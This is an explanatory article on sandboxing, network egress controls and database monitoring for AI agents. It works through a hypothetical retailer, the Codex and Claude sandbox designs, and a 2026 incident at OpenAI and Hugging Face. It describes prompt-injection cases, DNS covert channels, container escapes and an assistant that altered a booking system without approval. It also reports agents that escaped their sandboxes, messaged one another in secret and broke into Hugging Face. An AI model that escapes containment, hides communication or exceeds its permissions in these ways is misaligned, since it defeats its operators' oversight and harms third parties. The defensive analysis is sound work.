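# Sandboxing and independent database activity monitoring for AI agents

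## How an AI agent reaches a database, and where it can be stopped or observed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions that ordinary software carries out. Companies connect agents to their databases so that the agents can answer customers, write reports and investigate faults. Sandboxing confines an agent's code to an execution environment with restricted files, processes and network connections. Database activity monitoring (DAM) records and analyses the statements that reach a database, independently of the applications that send them. Both controls are older than language models, but agents are a new kind of database client. A conventional application mostly sends queries that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent can compose its next query from whatever it has just read.

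### One request, from message to rows

A hypothetical online retailer has 2 million customers in its database. Its customer-support agent makes 60,000 queries a day, about 42 a minute, and each task should read one customer's orders. Customer 48213 writes that a parcel has not arrived.

The message goes first to the harness, the program around the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a harness runs. The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any stored memory and the customer's text, and sends the list to the model. The model only produces text, and other software carries out any action that the text requests. If the text contains a tool call (a structured request to run a command, query or API operation), the harness parses it, runs the tool,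 appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

In the retailer's system, the tool call goes to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The harness first requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model picks one and the harness sends the call. In the version of the protocol released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse a tool without opening the request body. Here the header would contain the tool's name, `run_query`, but not the query itself. As a rough indication of how common this traffic has become, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software company, says in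 the same announcement that agents account for nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

The MCP server sends the database a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases:

```
SELECT order_id, status, shipped_on
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 48213;
```

Only the last line limits the result to one customer. The tool determines who writes that line. With a narrow tool such as `get_orders`, a developer wrote the statement in advance and the model supplies only the customer number. With a general tool such as `run_query`, the model writes the SQL. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit, a developers' conference, describe a design in between, where the server accepts a table, columns and filters, checks the table against a list and builds a read-only statement. The server does not accept raw SQL.

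General tools also turn one question into several calls. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) shows a typical trace, in which the agent lists the tables, fetches the columns of the relevant ones, drafts a query, passes it to a syntax checker and then runs it. Some models repeat or skip steps. If the support agent needs five queries for each task, its 60,000 queries cover 12,000 tasks.

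The MCP server can't run anything until the database accepts its connection. Opening a connection takes time, so servers usually keep a connection pool, a set of open connections that successive requests reuse. The pool logs in with a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. In the setup that Exasol's *Security and guardrails* documents for the Exasol database, the account's password is stored in plaintext in a configuration file on the user's machine.

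The login also determines whose name the database records. According to a 2026 column in ITWeb, an agent appears at the database as a login, either its own or the application's. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways to connect. If the server connects with a user name and password, or with an identity assigned by the cloud platform, the audit log shows the application's login. Only the third method, in which each service exchanges the user's token for one that the next service accepts, puts the user's name in the log. That method works for employees with company accounts, but the retailer's customers have no such accounts, so all 60,000 queries arrive under a single name.

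The database engine now checks whether the service account may read the `orders` table, runs the statement and returns the rows. Unless someone has set up finer rules, the engine doesn't check which customer the query is about, so an account that may read all orders could also get customer 48214's instead of customer 48213's. The rows pass back through the MCP server to the harness, which adds them to the message list, where they become part of the text the model uses to produce its next action.

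### Points of refusal and points of observation

Actions can be blocked at several points on this path and recorded at most of them. Four terms need explaining first. The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every program's requests for files, memory and network access. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds secrets and uses or issues them on the agent's behalf. The native audit log is the database engine's own record of activity.

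| Place | What it can refuse | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and MCP server | A tool, or arguments that fail a check | The conversation, the tool calls and their results |
| Sandbox and kernel | Files, programs and connections outside the permitted set | Programs that start, files they open, connections they make |
| Network exit | Destinations off the permitted list | Source, destination, time and volume; the SQL only where the traffic is readable |
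| Credential broker | A login that the task does not need | Each secret it issues or uses, and for which agent |
| Database engine | Tables, rows or operations outside the login's permissions | The statement, the login and the time |

The table omits the model's standing instructions because they cannot block a query. An instruction such as "read only the current customer's orders" can make a bad query less likely, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, so later text in the context can override it. A database permission applies regardless of what the model outputs.

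The logs also record different things. The harness log can show that customer 48213 asked about a parcel and that the model then chose a certain tool. The application writes this log itself, which is one reason to want a second record that the application cannot alter. The engine's log contains the statement it received but, in the retailer's case, nothing about the conversation behind it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to implement proper access controls ("must") but only recommends that clients log tool usage for audit ("should").

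Refusing an agent access can prevent useful work. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes access as a bigger obstacle than reasoning for agents that investigate faults in production databases. The database was behind a private network, an identity system and an access-control program that approved or refused every connection. The agent's sandbox was a poor substitute because it ran an older version of the software and some deadlocks appeared only under the production cluster's load. The paper proposes a query layer built for agents, since giving them blanket access would be unsafe. A support agent's needs are much easier to predict than a debugging agent's, so `get_orders` already provides most of the query layer it would need.

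### Three causes of harm

Suppose one of the day's 60,000 statements lacks its last line and returns the orders of all 2 million customers. This could have happened in three quite different ways, and the engine would log the same statement in each case.

The first is a mistake, with no attacker involved. The model leaves out the filter or matches on a surname instead of the customer number. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Security* that a badly worded request or drift in a long conversation can effectively override an agent's instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Agents Under Attack* that an agent has little information about the size of tables or the spread of values in them, so a valid query can tie up the whole database. They also warn that security rules given early in a session may have less effect as intermediate results pile up in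 the context.

The second is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source enters the model's prompt and changes what the model does. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and types the instruction into the chat. In the indirect form, someone plants the instruction in material that the agent will read later. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of a merchant who writes a product description for a matcha tea that includes an order to delete the users table. When someone asks an agent to summarize the products, it reads the description and deletes the table.

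A support agent is vulnerable here because its job is to read what strangers write. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database through an account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows a login may read, so a carefully worded ticket could steer it into disclosing private data. Supabase, the company that makes the database service, replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported a leak of this kind, and that the weakness comes from how language models interact with tools and is not specific to MCP. Both points seem right, and the second implies that replacing MCP with another protocol would not remove the problem.

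Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker enters SQL into a web form, because the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent defense because they process instructions and data as a single stream of text and predict what comes next. He advises designers to prioritize deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do over filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model.

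The third cause is a model that exceeds its task to reach a goal. Here too there is no attacker, and the model has not misread anything. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small Australian case. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user wanted the classes but had approved neither step, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. At the retailer, an agent might similarly read the neighbours' orders to find out whether the courier swapped two labels. This could solve the case, but it would also disclose other people's data to a process that had no legitimate reason to see it.

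Official documents treat this cause separately from attacks. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes adversarial data from uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective, and lists deliberately backdoored models as a further risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), covers behaviour risks and privilege risks under separate headings.

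A model that reliably keeps to its task would, by definition, eliminate the third cause. It would still make mistakes because of missing information and limited skill, although better models should make fewer. Training can help a model resist more prompt injection attempts, but these attacks exploit its willingness to follow instructions. Chhabra and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded half the time against eight defences. The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones may do much better. But even a model that resists 99.9% of attempts fails on average once in a thousand, and an attacker can make a thousand attempts through a public chat window.

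Some harm does not depend on the model's conduct. A thief may use the service account's password, or a bug in the MCP server may insert the wrong customer number. Wang and colleagues add that a series of logged queries can together disclose something that no single query would reveal, even though each query is legitimate.

### Why isolation and monitoring need each other

Sandboxes, network rules, restricted credentials and database permissions are preventive controls, which stop an action before it takes effect. A monitor that records queries is a detective control. It reveals actions that have happened or are under way, so that someone can limit the damage. If the monitor can also block queries, it is preventive too.

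Suppose the retailer's sandbox works perfectly and allows only one outbound connection, to the database. A query for one customer and a query for all 2 million both use that connection, so the sandbox's rules treat them the same. Database permissions restrict the agent further, but any customer may write to the retailer today, so an ordinary grant on the `orders` table has to cover all of them.

Without isolation, a monitor records the statement that returned every order and perhaps raises an alert, but by the time anyone reads the alert, the rows are in the model's context or have been passed on from there. A database monitor also covers only what passes through that database. If the agent can run code freely, its code can send a file of results to an outside server, or find a second password in a configuration file and connect to another database that nobody monitors. The first database's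 record would contain neither step. Isolation closes those other routes, which makes the database record close to a full account of what the agent did with the data.

Permissions also depend on monitoring. The retailer first has to guess what access a task requires, and it can then use the record of queries to correct those guesses. If the support account has not queried the `payments` table in three months, it probably does not need to read it. The official advice in ASD's 1 May summary (ASD, 2026) calls for strict privilege controls together with continuous monitoring, and a 24 July ASD notice adds alerts and a way to interrupt or halt the agent.

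Refused requests are also worth recording. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so failed tool calls and API calls may expose it early. When the database refuses the support account's request for a table it has never used, no data has left, and the security team has a reason to review the conversation that led to the request.

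## Isolating the processes that run an agent's code

Many agents write scripts, run them and read the output. A support agent that can only call `get_orders` does not, but suppose the retailer also lets it write and run scripts to compare a courier's delivery file with the dates of an order. Each script runs as a process, which normally has all the rights of the account that started it.

One such script opens two files. `courier.csv` is in the workspace, the folder the retailer has set aside for the task. The other is the configuration file with the MCP server's database password, which the task does not need. The script cannot read the disk directly, so it opens each file by making a system call, a request to the kernel. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in which software handles that call. The retailer has to trust that software, because a fault in it can undo the isolation.

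### From rules on a process to a separate kernel

The lightest mechanisms are rules that the host's kernel applies to a process and every process it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt does this by enforcing a written policy. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), a practitioner's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes a policy that denies everything by default, then allows all reads and allows writes only in certain folders. Under that policy, the script could read the password file but not change it.

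Linux has several such tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own arrangement of folders. The core of the command in the same account is:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD
```

This makes the whole disk readable but only the current folder writable. Here too, the script can read the password. Landlock takes lists of folders that a process may read or write, and the kernel blocks the process from opening files anywhere else. Seccomp can block whole types of system calls.

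*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a script may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides the rest, such as whether a particular connection may go ahead. If the policy leaves out the folder with the password, the kernel refuses the script's call to read it. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of this kind, and all came out as the policy required. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they provide little evidence of how well the sandbox would withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng exclude faults in the host kernel from their analysis, and they recommend a microVM instead for hostile code from many customers on one machine.

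A container packages a program together with the files it needs. Linux namespaces give the container its own view of files, processes and the network, and cgroups limit its memory and processor time. When a script in the container tries to open the host's password file, the kernel looks for that path in the container's own file tree, so the script can't find the host's file unless someone has mounted the host's folder there.

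All containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, so a kernel fault exploitable from one container endangers the others. The retailer also has to trust the software that starts the containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, that exposed the host's files until runc's developers patched it. The paper also reports that capable frontier models could find and exploit known kinds of container weakness in the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark, and stronger models have appeared since.

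gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. The Sentry receives the script's system calls and handles most of them itself, while the Gofer passes file requests on to the host. The script can therefore open `courier.csv` without ever calling the host's kernel directly. The retailer now has to trust gVisor, and it still has to trust the host kernel for the smaller set of calls that gVisor makes.

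Whole agents can run this way. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published on the gVisor project's own site, Perot and Chen (2026) put three agents, their browsers and their models into gVisor sandboxes. A process with administrator rights inside such a sandbox has no such rights on the host. Perot and Chen assigned fixed addresses because one tool's way of finding other containers by name did not work with gVisor's network software. They also switched on an option that lets sandboxes use the host's Unix sockets, through which programs on the same machine communicate. Each option of this kind widens what the sandbox can reach, so knowing that a design uses gVisor is not enough to judge how strong its isolation is.

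A microVM gives the script its own complete Linux kernel, running on simulated hardware. This guest kernel searches for the password file on a virtual disk that doesn't contain it. When the guest needs data from that disk, the host receives a request for blocks of storage, without a file path. Firecracker is a small program that creates microVMs, and Kata Containers runs each container inside one. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox for agents, uses Firecracker because it simulates only a few devices and starts microVMs fast enough to give every job its own.

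The retailer now has to trust both Firecracker (or its equivalent) and the hypervisor, which shares the real hardware among virtual machines. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) points out that KVM, the hypervisor under Firecracker and often under Kata, is part of the Linux kernel. The retailer therefore still has to trust the host's kernel, although the guest has a much narrower path to it. This objection is correct, although Moore and Zenla have an interest in making it because they work for Edera, which makes a competing product on a different hypervisor.

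The ranking from weakest to strongest rests more on these architectural arguments than on tests. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that a microVM isolates better than a container, but considers Seatbelt hard to place because its rank depends on the attacker being considered. Configuration also matters, since a strict Landlock policy that hides the password file protects the retailer better than a container with the whole home folder mounted.

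### What isolation costs

In January 2025, Moore and Zenla published measurements of four systems on the same eight-core server. They averaged five runs and included everything from launch to a running container.

| System | Start-up (milliseconds) | Processor test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | 572 | 368 |
| gVisor | 684 | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2,422 | 184 |

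Moore and Zenla's start-up time for Firecracker is longer than the boot times in *Tracekit Box*, which are in the low hundreds of milliseconds. They explain that their figure covers the whole container start, while the lower figures cover only the boot of the machine. They attribute Firecracker's poor processor result to the software that connected it to the container system, which probably used only part of the four processors it had.

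Process rules add far less overhead. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time for Sandlock, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Redis, a data store, handled about 75,000 write requests a second with or without the sandbox. But a short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor had to check the connection. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock themselves and timed only Sandlock and Docker, on one workstation.

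If each of the support agent's 12,000 daily tasks started a fresh Firecracker machine at 2.4 seconds, customers would wait a combined eight hours a day. With Sandlock, the total would be about a minute. The retailer could avoid most of the wait by starting machines before it needs them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes pools of this kind for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers. Kubernetes also lets an administrator choose gVisor or Kata through one setting, without rebuilding the container.

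Keeping a pool of microVMs waiting saves startup time but uses more memory. Sandboxes built from process rules or ordinary containers share the host's kernel, but each microVM has its own kernel and share of memory. Twenty waiting machines with 1 GB each could take up 20 GB, or less if the host can withhold memory until a machine has work. Moore and Zenla say that Edera's idle machines can start with no memory.

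gVisor is slow at handling system calls. In Moore and Zenla's tests, it took longer than Docker to start processes because each call passes through an additional program. Kata and Firecracker were faster than Docker here because the guest kernel handles such calls itself. But in a realistic mixed workload, compiling a Linux kernel, Edera's product was 5% slower than Docker and beat gVisor by 59% and Kata by 52%. A retailer would notice these differences if its agent compiled software all day, but not if the agent read a small delivery file.

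Agents also spend much of their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a model's reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads had 20% to 40% overhead, but this did not noticeably affect the agents' response times. *Airlock* (2026) measured a different sandbox with the agent OpenClaw. Local work per task rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds (33%), but the whole task took only 7% longer because model calls made up more than 70% of the total time. At least for tasks like these, the slowdown is a weak reason to run an agent without a sandbox.

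Virtual machines can also require more expensive servers. Kata and Firecracker need processor features that many rented cloud servers do not make available. A whole physical server at Amazon has these features, but Moore and Zenla put its price at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest shared server.

### The designs of Codex and Claude

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the company isolates its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* does the same for Claude in the chat service claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code, and Cowork, an agent for office work. The table draws on both documents.

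| Product | Isolation | Files that the agent's commands can use |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, OpenAI's own design on Windows | Reads almost anywhere, writes in the workspace |
| Codex cloud | Containers that OpenAI manages | Files inside the container |
| claude.ai | gVisor containers on Anthropic's side | A file system that lasts for one session |
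| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Reads allowed, writes in the workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder that the user selected and a settings folder |

Codex on a user's computer has to work with the developer's existing compilers, scripts and version control. Its commands can therefore read widely, and every program they start is subject to the same limits. Network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Permissions* allows writes to the system's temporary folders as well as the workspace. When a command needs more than the sandbox permits, Codex asks the user for approval.

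Windows had no ready-made mechanism that suited this purpose. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the options OpenAI rejected. AppContainer, Windows's native sandbox, is meant for programs whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that cannot work directly on the developer's files, and the Home edition of Windows does not include it. OpenAI instead runs commands under separate Windows accounts. A command can write a file only if both its account and an identity that exists only for the sandbox have permission.

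An early version of OpenAI's sandbox blocked network access by changing settings that most programs check before they connect. Any program could ignore those settings, so they did not isolate the agent's processes. The same is true of any sandbox rule that a process can opt out of. OpenAI replaced the settings with firewall rules for the separate account, which required an administrator's approval at installation.

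Claude Code began without a sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. The prompts therefore interrupted users many times for each action they refused, though the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless. When Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

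A later feature lets a model approve commands in the user's place. Anthropic reports that the feature blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond the task, which is why Anthropic treats it as an addition to the sandbox rather than a replacement.

Wide read access can expose credentials stored on the computer. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the instruction came from the user, there was little to indicate an attack. Under Codex's default settings, a command could probably have read the same credentials, and only the network rule would have kept them on the computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains how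 to block commands from reading particular files, and anyone who keeps a database password in a configuration file should use that option.

Cowork's users often cannot judge a shell command, so Anthropic runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, whose protection does not depend on their approval. The machine has its own kernel and can access only the folders that Cowork mounts. A user can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. At first the harness also ran inside the machine, but then any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside.

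The security software that companies install on employees' computers also could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine, which it detects only as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. A company that introduces strong isolation may therefore lose a record it used to have, and needs to arrange another before the agent starts work.

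These designs help only if people use the sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who use coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited the respondents mostly from his own professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### What process isolation leaves open

A sandbox restricts a process while it runs, but the files the process writes remain afterwards. If the support agent edits a reporting script in its workspace and an employee later runs that script from an ordinary account, the script has all the employee's rights. An attacker who reached the agent through a customer's message could have chosen what the script does.

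Codex guards against part of this by keeping the folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only inside the writable workspace. Git, for example, can automatically run scripts stored in `.git`. Codex cannot make ordinary source files read-only, because the agent's job is to change them. Sandlock can collect all of a command's changes in a separate layer, which the user inspects and then accepts or discards. This works only if someone examines the changes, so it suits a weekly report better than 12,000 daily tasks. For the daily tasks, the retailer could run the agent's scripts only inside the sandbox and never copy them out.

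A file can instead take effect before the sandbox or the user's consent applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project's settings file could start a command before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has answered.

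Tools can also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and broke when the machine changed. Some also had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Administrators decide which of these servers to allow, and those run like any other software the user has installed.

The retailer's sandbox confines the agent's Python scripts, but `run_query` sends its statements from the MCP server, which runs outside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng suggest that an MCP server could run each tool call as a separate process with its own restrictions. That would limit the damage from a faulty or malicious tool, but a valid query would still go through. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool that its developer has marked as destructive, which helps only if the developer marked it correctly.

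The remaining gap is that an agent may run without its sandbox. GitLab, a service that hosts software projects, lets agents carry out jobs called flows on its customers' build machines. It isolates the flows with the sandbox software that Anthropic developed for Claude Code and later released. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow runs without isolation if this software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs. The flow can then reach any destination the build machine can, and the job log contains a warning. Engineers call this failing open, because work continues without a safeguard. Users of Cursor, a code editor with an agent, report similar behavior in the support thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, where the agent continued with a list of approved commands.

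GitLab now offers a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that stops the job in that case and that individual projects cannot switch off. GitLab acknowledges that the check looks for a command named `srt`, and that a project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab's *Security considerations* adds that the setup script runs outside the sandbox with the user's access tokens available, and recommends that designated reviewers approve any change to the file that defines the script. An administrator who relies on the setting should therefore also control the image and the script.

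A strict sandbox can block legitimate work. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a change to the default configuration on 3 June left many projects unable to start flows while the sandbox was active, because the sandbox's network component did not support one type of connection. Projects with customised setups continued to work. People are tempted to turn the sandbox off after incidents like this, and an unattended agent could then run without it for weeks.

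Smaller obstacles create similar pressure. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes an agent that tried to copy a project into the temporary folder, received the error "Read-only file system" and copied it to its working folder instead. The proposal argues that models have learned to use the temporary folder and that blocking it brings no meaningful security benefit. GitLab's documentation now lists the folder as writable. The exception seems sensible as long as no program outside the sandbox runs files from that folder.

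Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a Docker container that blocks the system calls it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to configure the container to provide isolation and run Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox disabled. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI does not let its own staff disable the sandbox; a configuration in its *Running Codex safely* permits only the two sandboxed modes.

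The retailer can also test whether a setting works as the administrator intended. Before each task, a short script in the sandbox could try to open the file that contains the database password. If the script succeeds, the harness should not start the agent.

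## Restricting the agent's network connections

If a script in the retailer's sandbox did read the database password, rules on outbound traffic could still stop it from sending the password out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists these rules first among its mandatory controls for coding agents. Without access to arbitrary sites, an agent needs a further exploit before it can send data to an attacker or give the attacker a remote session.

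### How a proxy handles a request

Suppose a script needs a delivery date from the courier's website. Under default-deny egress, the retailer blocks every outbound connection from the sandbox except those it has specifically allowed. Often the only one allowed is to a proxy, a program that forwards requests on behalf of others. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't change its rules. A request then goes through four steps:

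1. The script asks the proxy for a page at `api.courier.example`. If the script tries to contact the courier directly, a firewall drops the connection.
2. The proxy looks for that name on its allowlist, the list of permitted destinations, and refuses the request if the name is missing.
3. The proxy checks the method, which indicates the kind of operation. GET normally reads a page and POST sends data, so the retailer allows only GET here.
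4. The proxy looks up the courier's numeric address, confirms that it lies outside the retailer's own network, fetches the page and logs the request.

The firewall in the first step makes this proxy compulsory, unlike the network settings in the early Codex sandbox for Windows. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends a similar design on a separate network segment, so that an agent has no general route to the internet even if every inner layer of isolation fails.

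The method check doesn't stop a script from sending out customer data, because the script can put the data in the URL of a GET request. The retailer therefore has to trust the courier's site with anything the script can read.

### Name lookups and encrypted traffic

Programs refer to sites by name, but networks deliver traffic to numeric addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. A computer sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls.

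A DNS lookup can carry a message. If a script looks up `48213-overdue.attacker.example`, the owner of `attacker.example` receives the text `48213-overdue`, even if the firewall blocks all connections to that site. The DNS response can also carry text back. In September 2026, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot, according to Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

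The simplest control is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. The script passes the hostname to the proxy, which looks it up only after checking the allowlist. If a program must do its own lookups, the retailer can provide a resolver that answers only for permitted names. The firewall must then block all other resolvers, including those that accept queries over HTTPS.

Encryption limits the third step of the proxy's check. To reach an encrypted site, a script normally requests a tunnel through the proxy to a named host, then sets up encryption directly with that host. The proxy can log the host's name, the time and the volume of data, but it can't read the method, the page's address or the content. It could therefore allow or block the courier's site as a whole, but it couldn't apply different rules to GET and POST requests.

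To apply finer rules, the retailer needs an intercepting proxy. The retailer installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again for the courier. Programs that accept only the courier's own certificate stop working. Passwords and customer data also pass through the proxy in readable form, which gives attackers a reason to target it.

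Direct database connections do not use web requests, so an ordinary web proxy can only tunnel them. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy cannot read the SQL.

### Why an allowlist grants more than it lists

Anthropic describes a case in which files leaked through a permitted destination. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so `api.anthropic.com` was on the allowlist. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

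Anthropic now intercepts this traffic and accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. It now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting a capability, because the agent can use every function at that address. Anthropic also notes that the proxy it had built itself failed, while gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor had been dependable.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach everything the service can reach. The sandbox's isolation therefore depends partly on the service's security, but the allowlist shows only the service's name.

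Suppose the retailer lets the agent's scripts query orders through an internal gateway, the only entry on the allowlist. The gateway also connects to the payments database, because the finance department uses it, and can save large results to cloud storage. An agent might reach the payments data by exploiting a flaw in the gateway. If the gateway lets every caller save results to cloud storage, the agent could do that without exploiting a flaw.

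GitLab recommends four measures for package services that also suit this gateway. The retailer should block functions the agent doesn't need, such as administration and export. It should limit the gateway's outbound connections to the orders database, which in practice means a separate gateway for agents. It should monitor the gateway for unusual traffic. It should also treat the gateway as if it faced the internet, because any customer can write text that influences the agent calling it.

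The database server also needs limits on its outbound connections. Some database engines can fetch a file from a web address or query another database as part of an ordinary SQL statement. If the server has open internet access, such a statement bypasses the proxy.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

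OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the network boundary that should have contained the agents. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages.

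Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a service they were permitted to use, to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf. They also used it to leave messages for one another. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. The network rules outside the sandbox still worked after the inner isolation had failed, but they did not cover Artifactory.

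Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. They needed no more permission to post a message than to install a package, so a rule that only checked destinations could not have stopped them from posting.

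The two OpenAI documents give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and resumed the evaluations |
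| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated an alert, began stopping ExploitGym, notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop the evaluation. The responders on 27 June had traced the message board to ExploitGym, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

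The July repair removed a password that many agents shared and blocked the known flaws, but Artifactory could still connect to the whole internet. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had used it to reach an outside website. As long as Artifactory had that access, fixing individual flaws could not stop agents from reaching the internet through it.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It also denied all outbound traffic at first and required a microVM for every workload. Its longer-term design has separate network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster, and prevents workloads from changing their own network limits. High-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for specific workflows.

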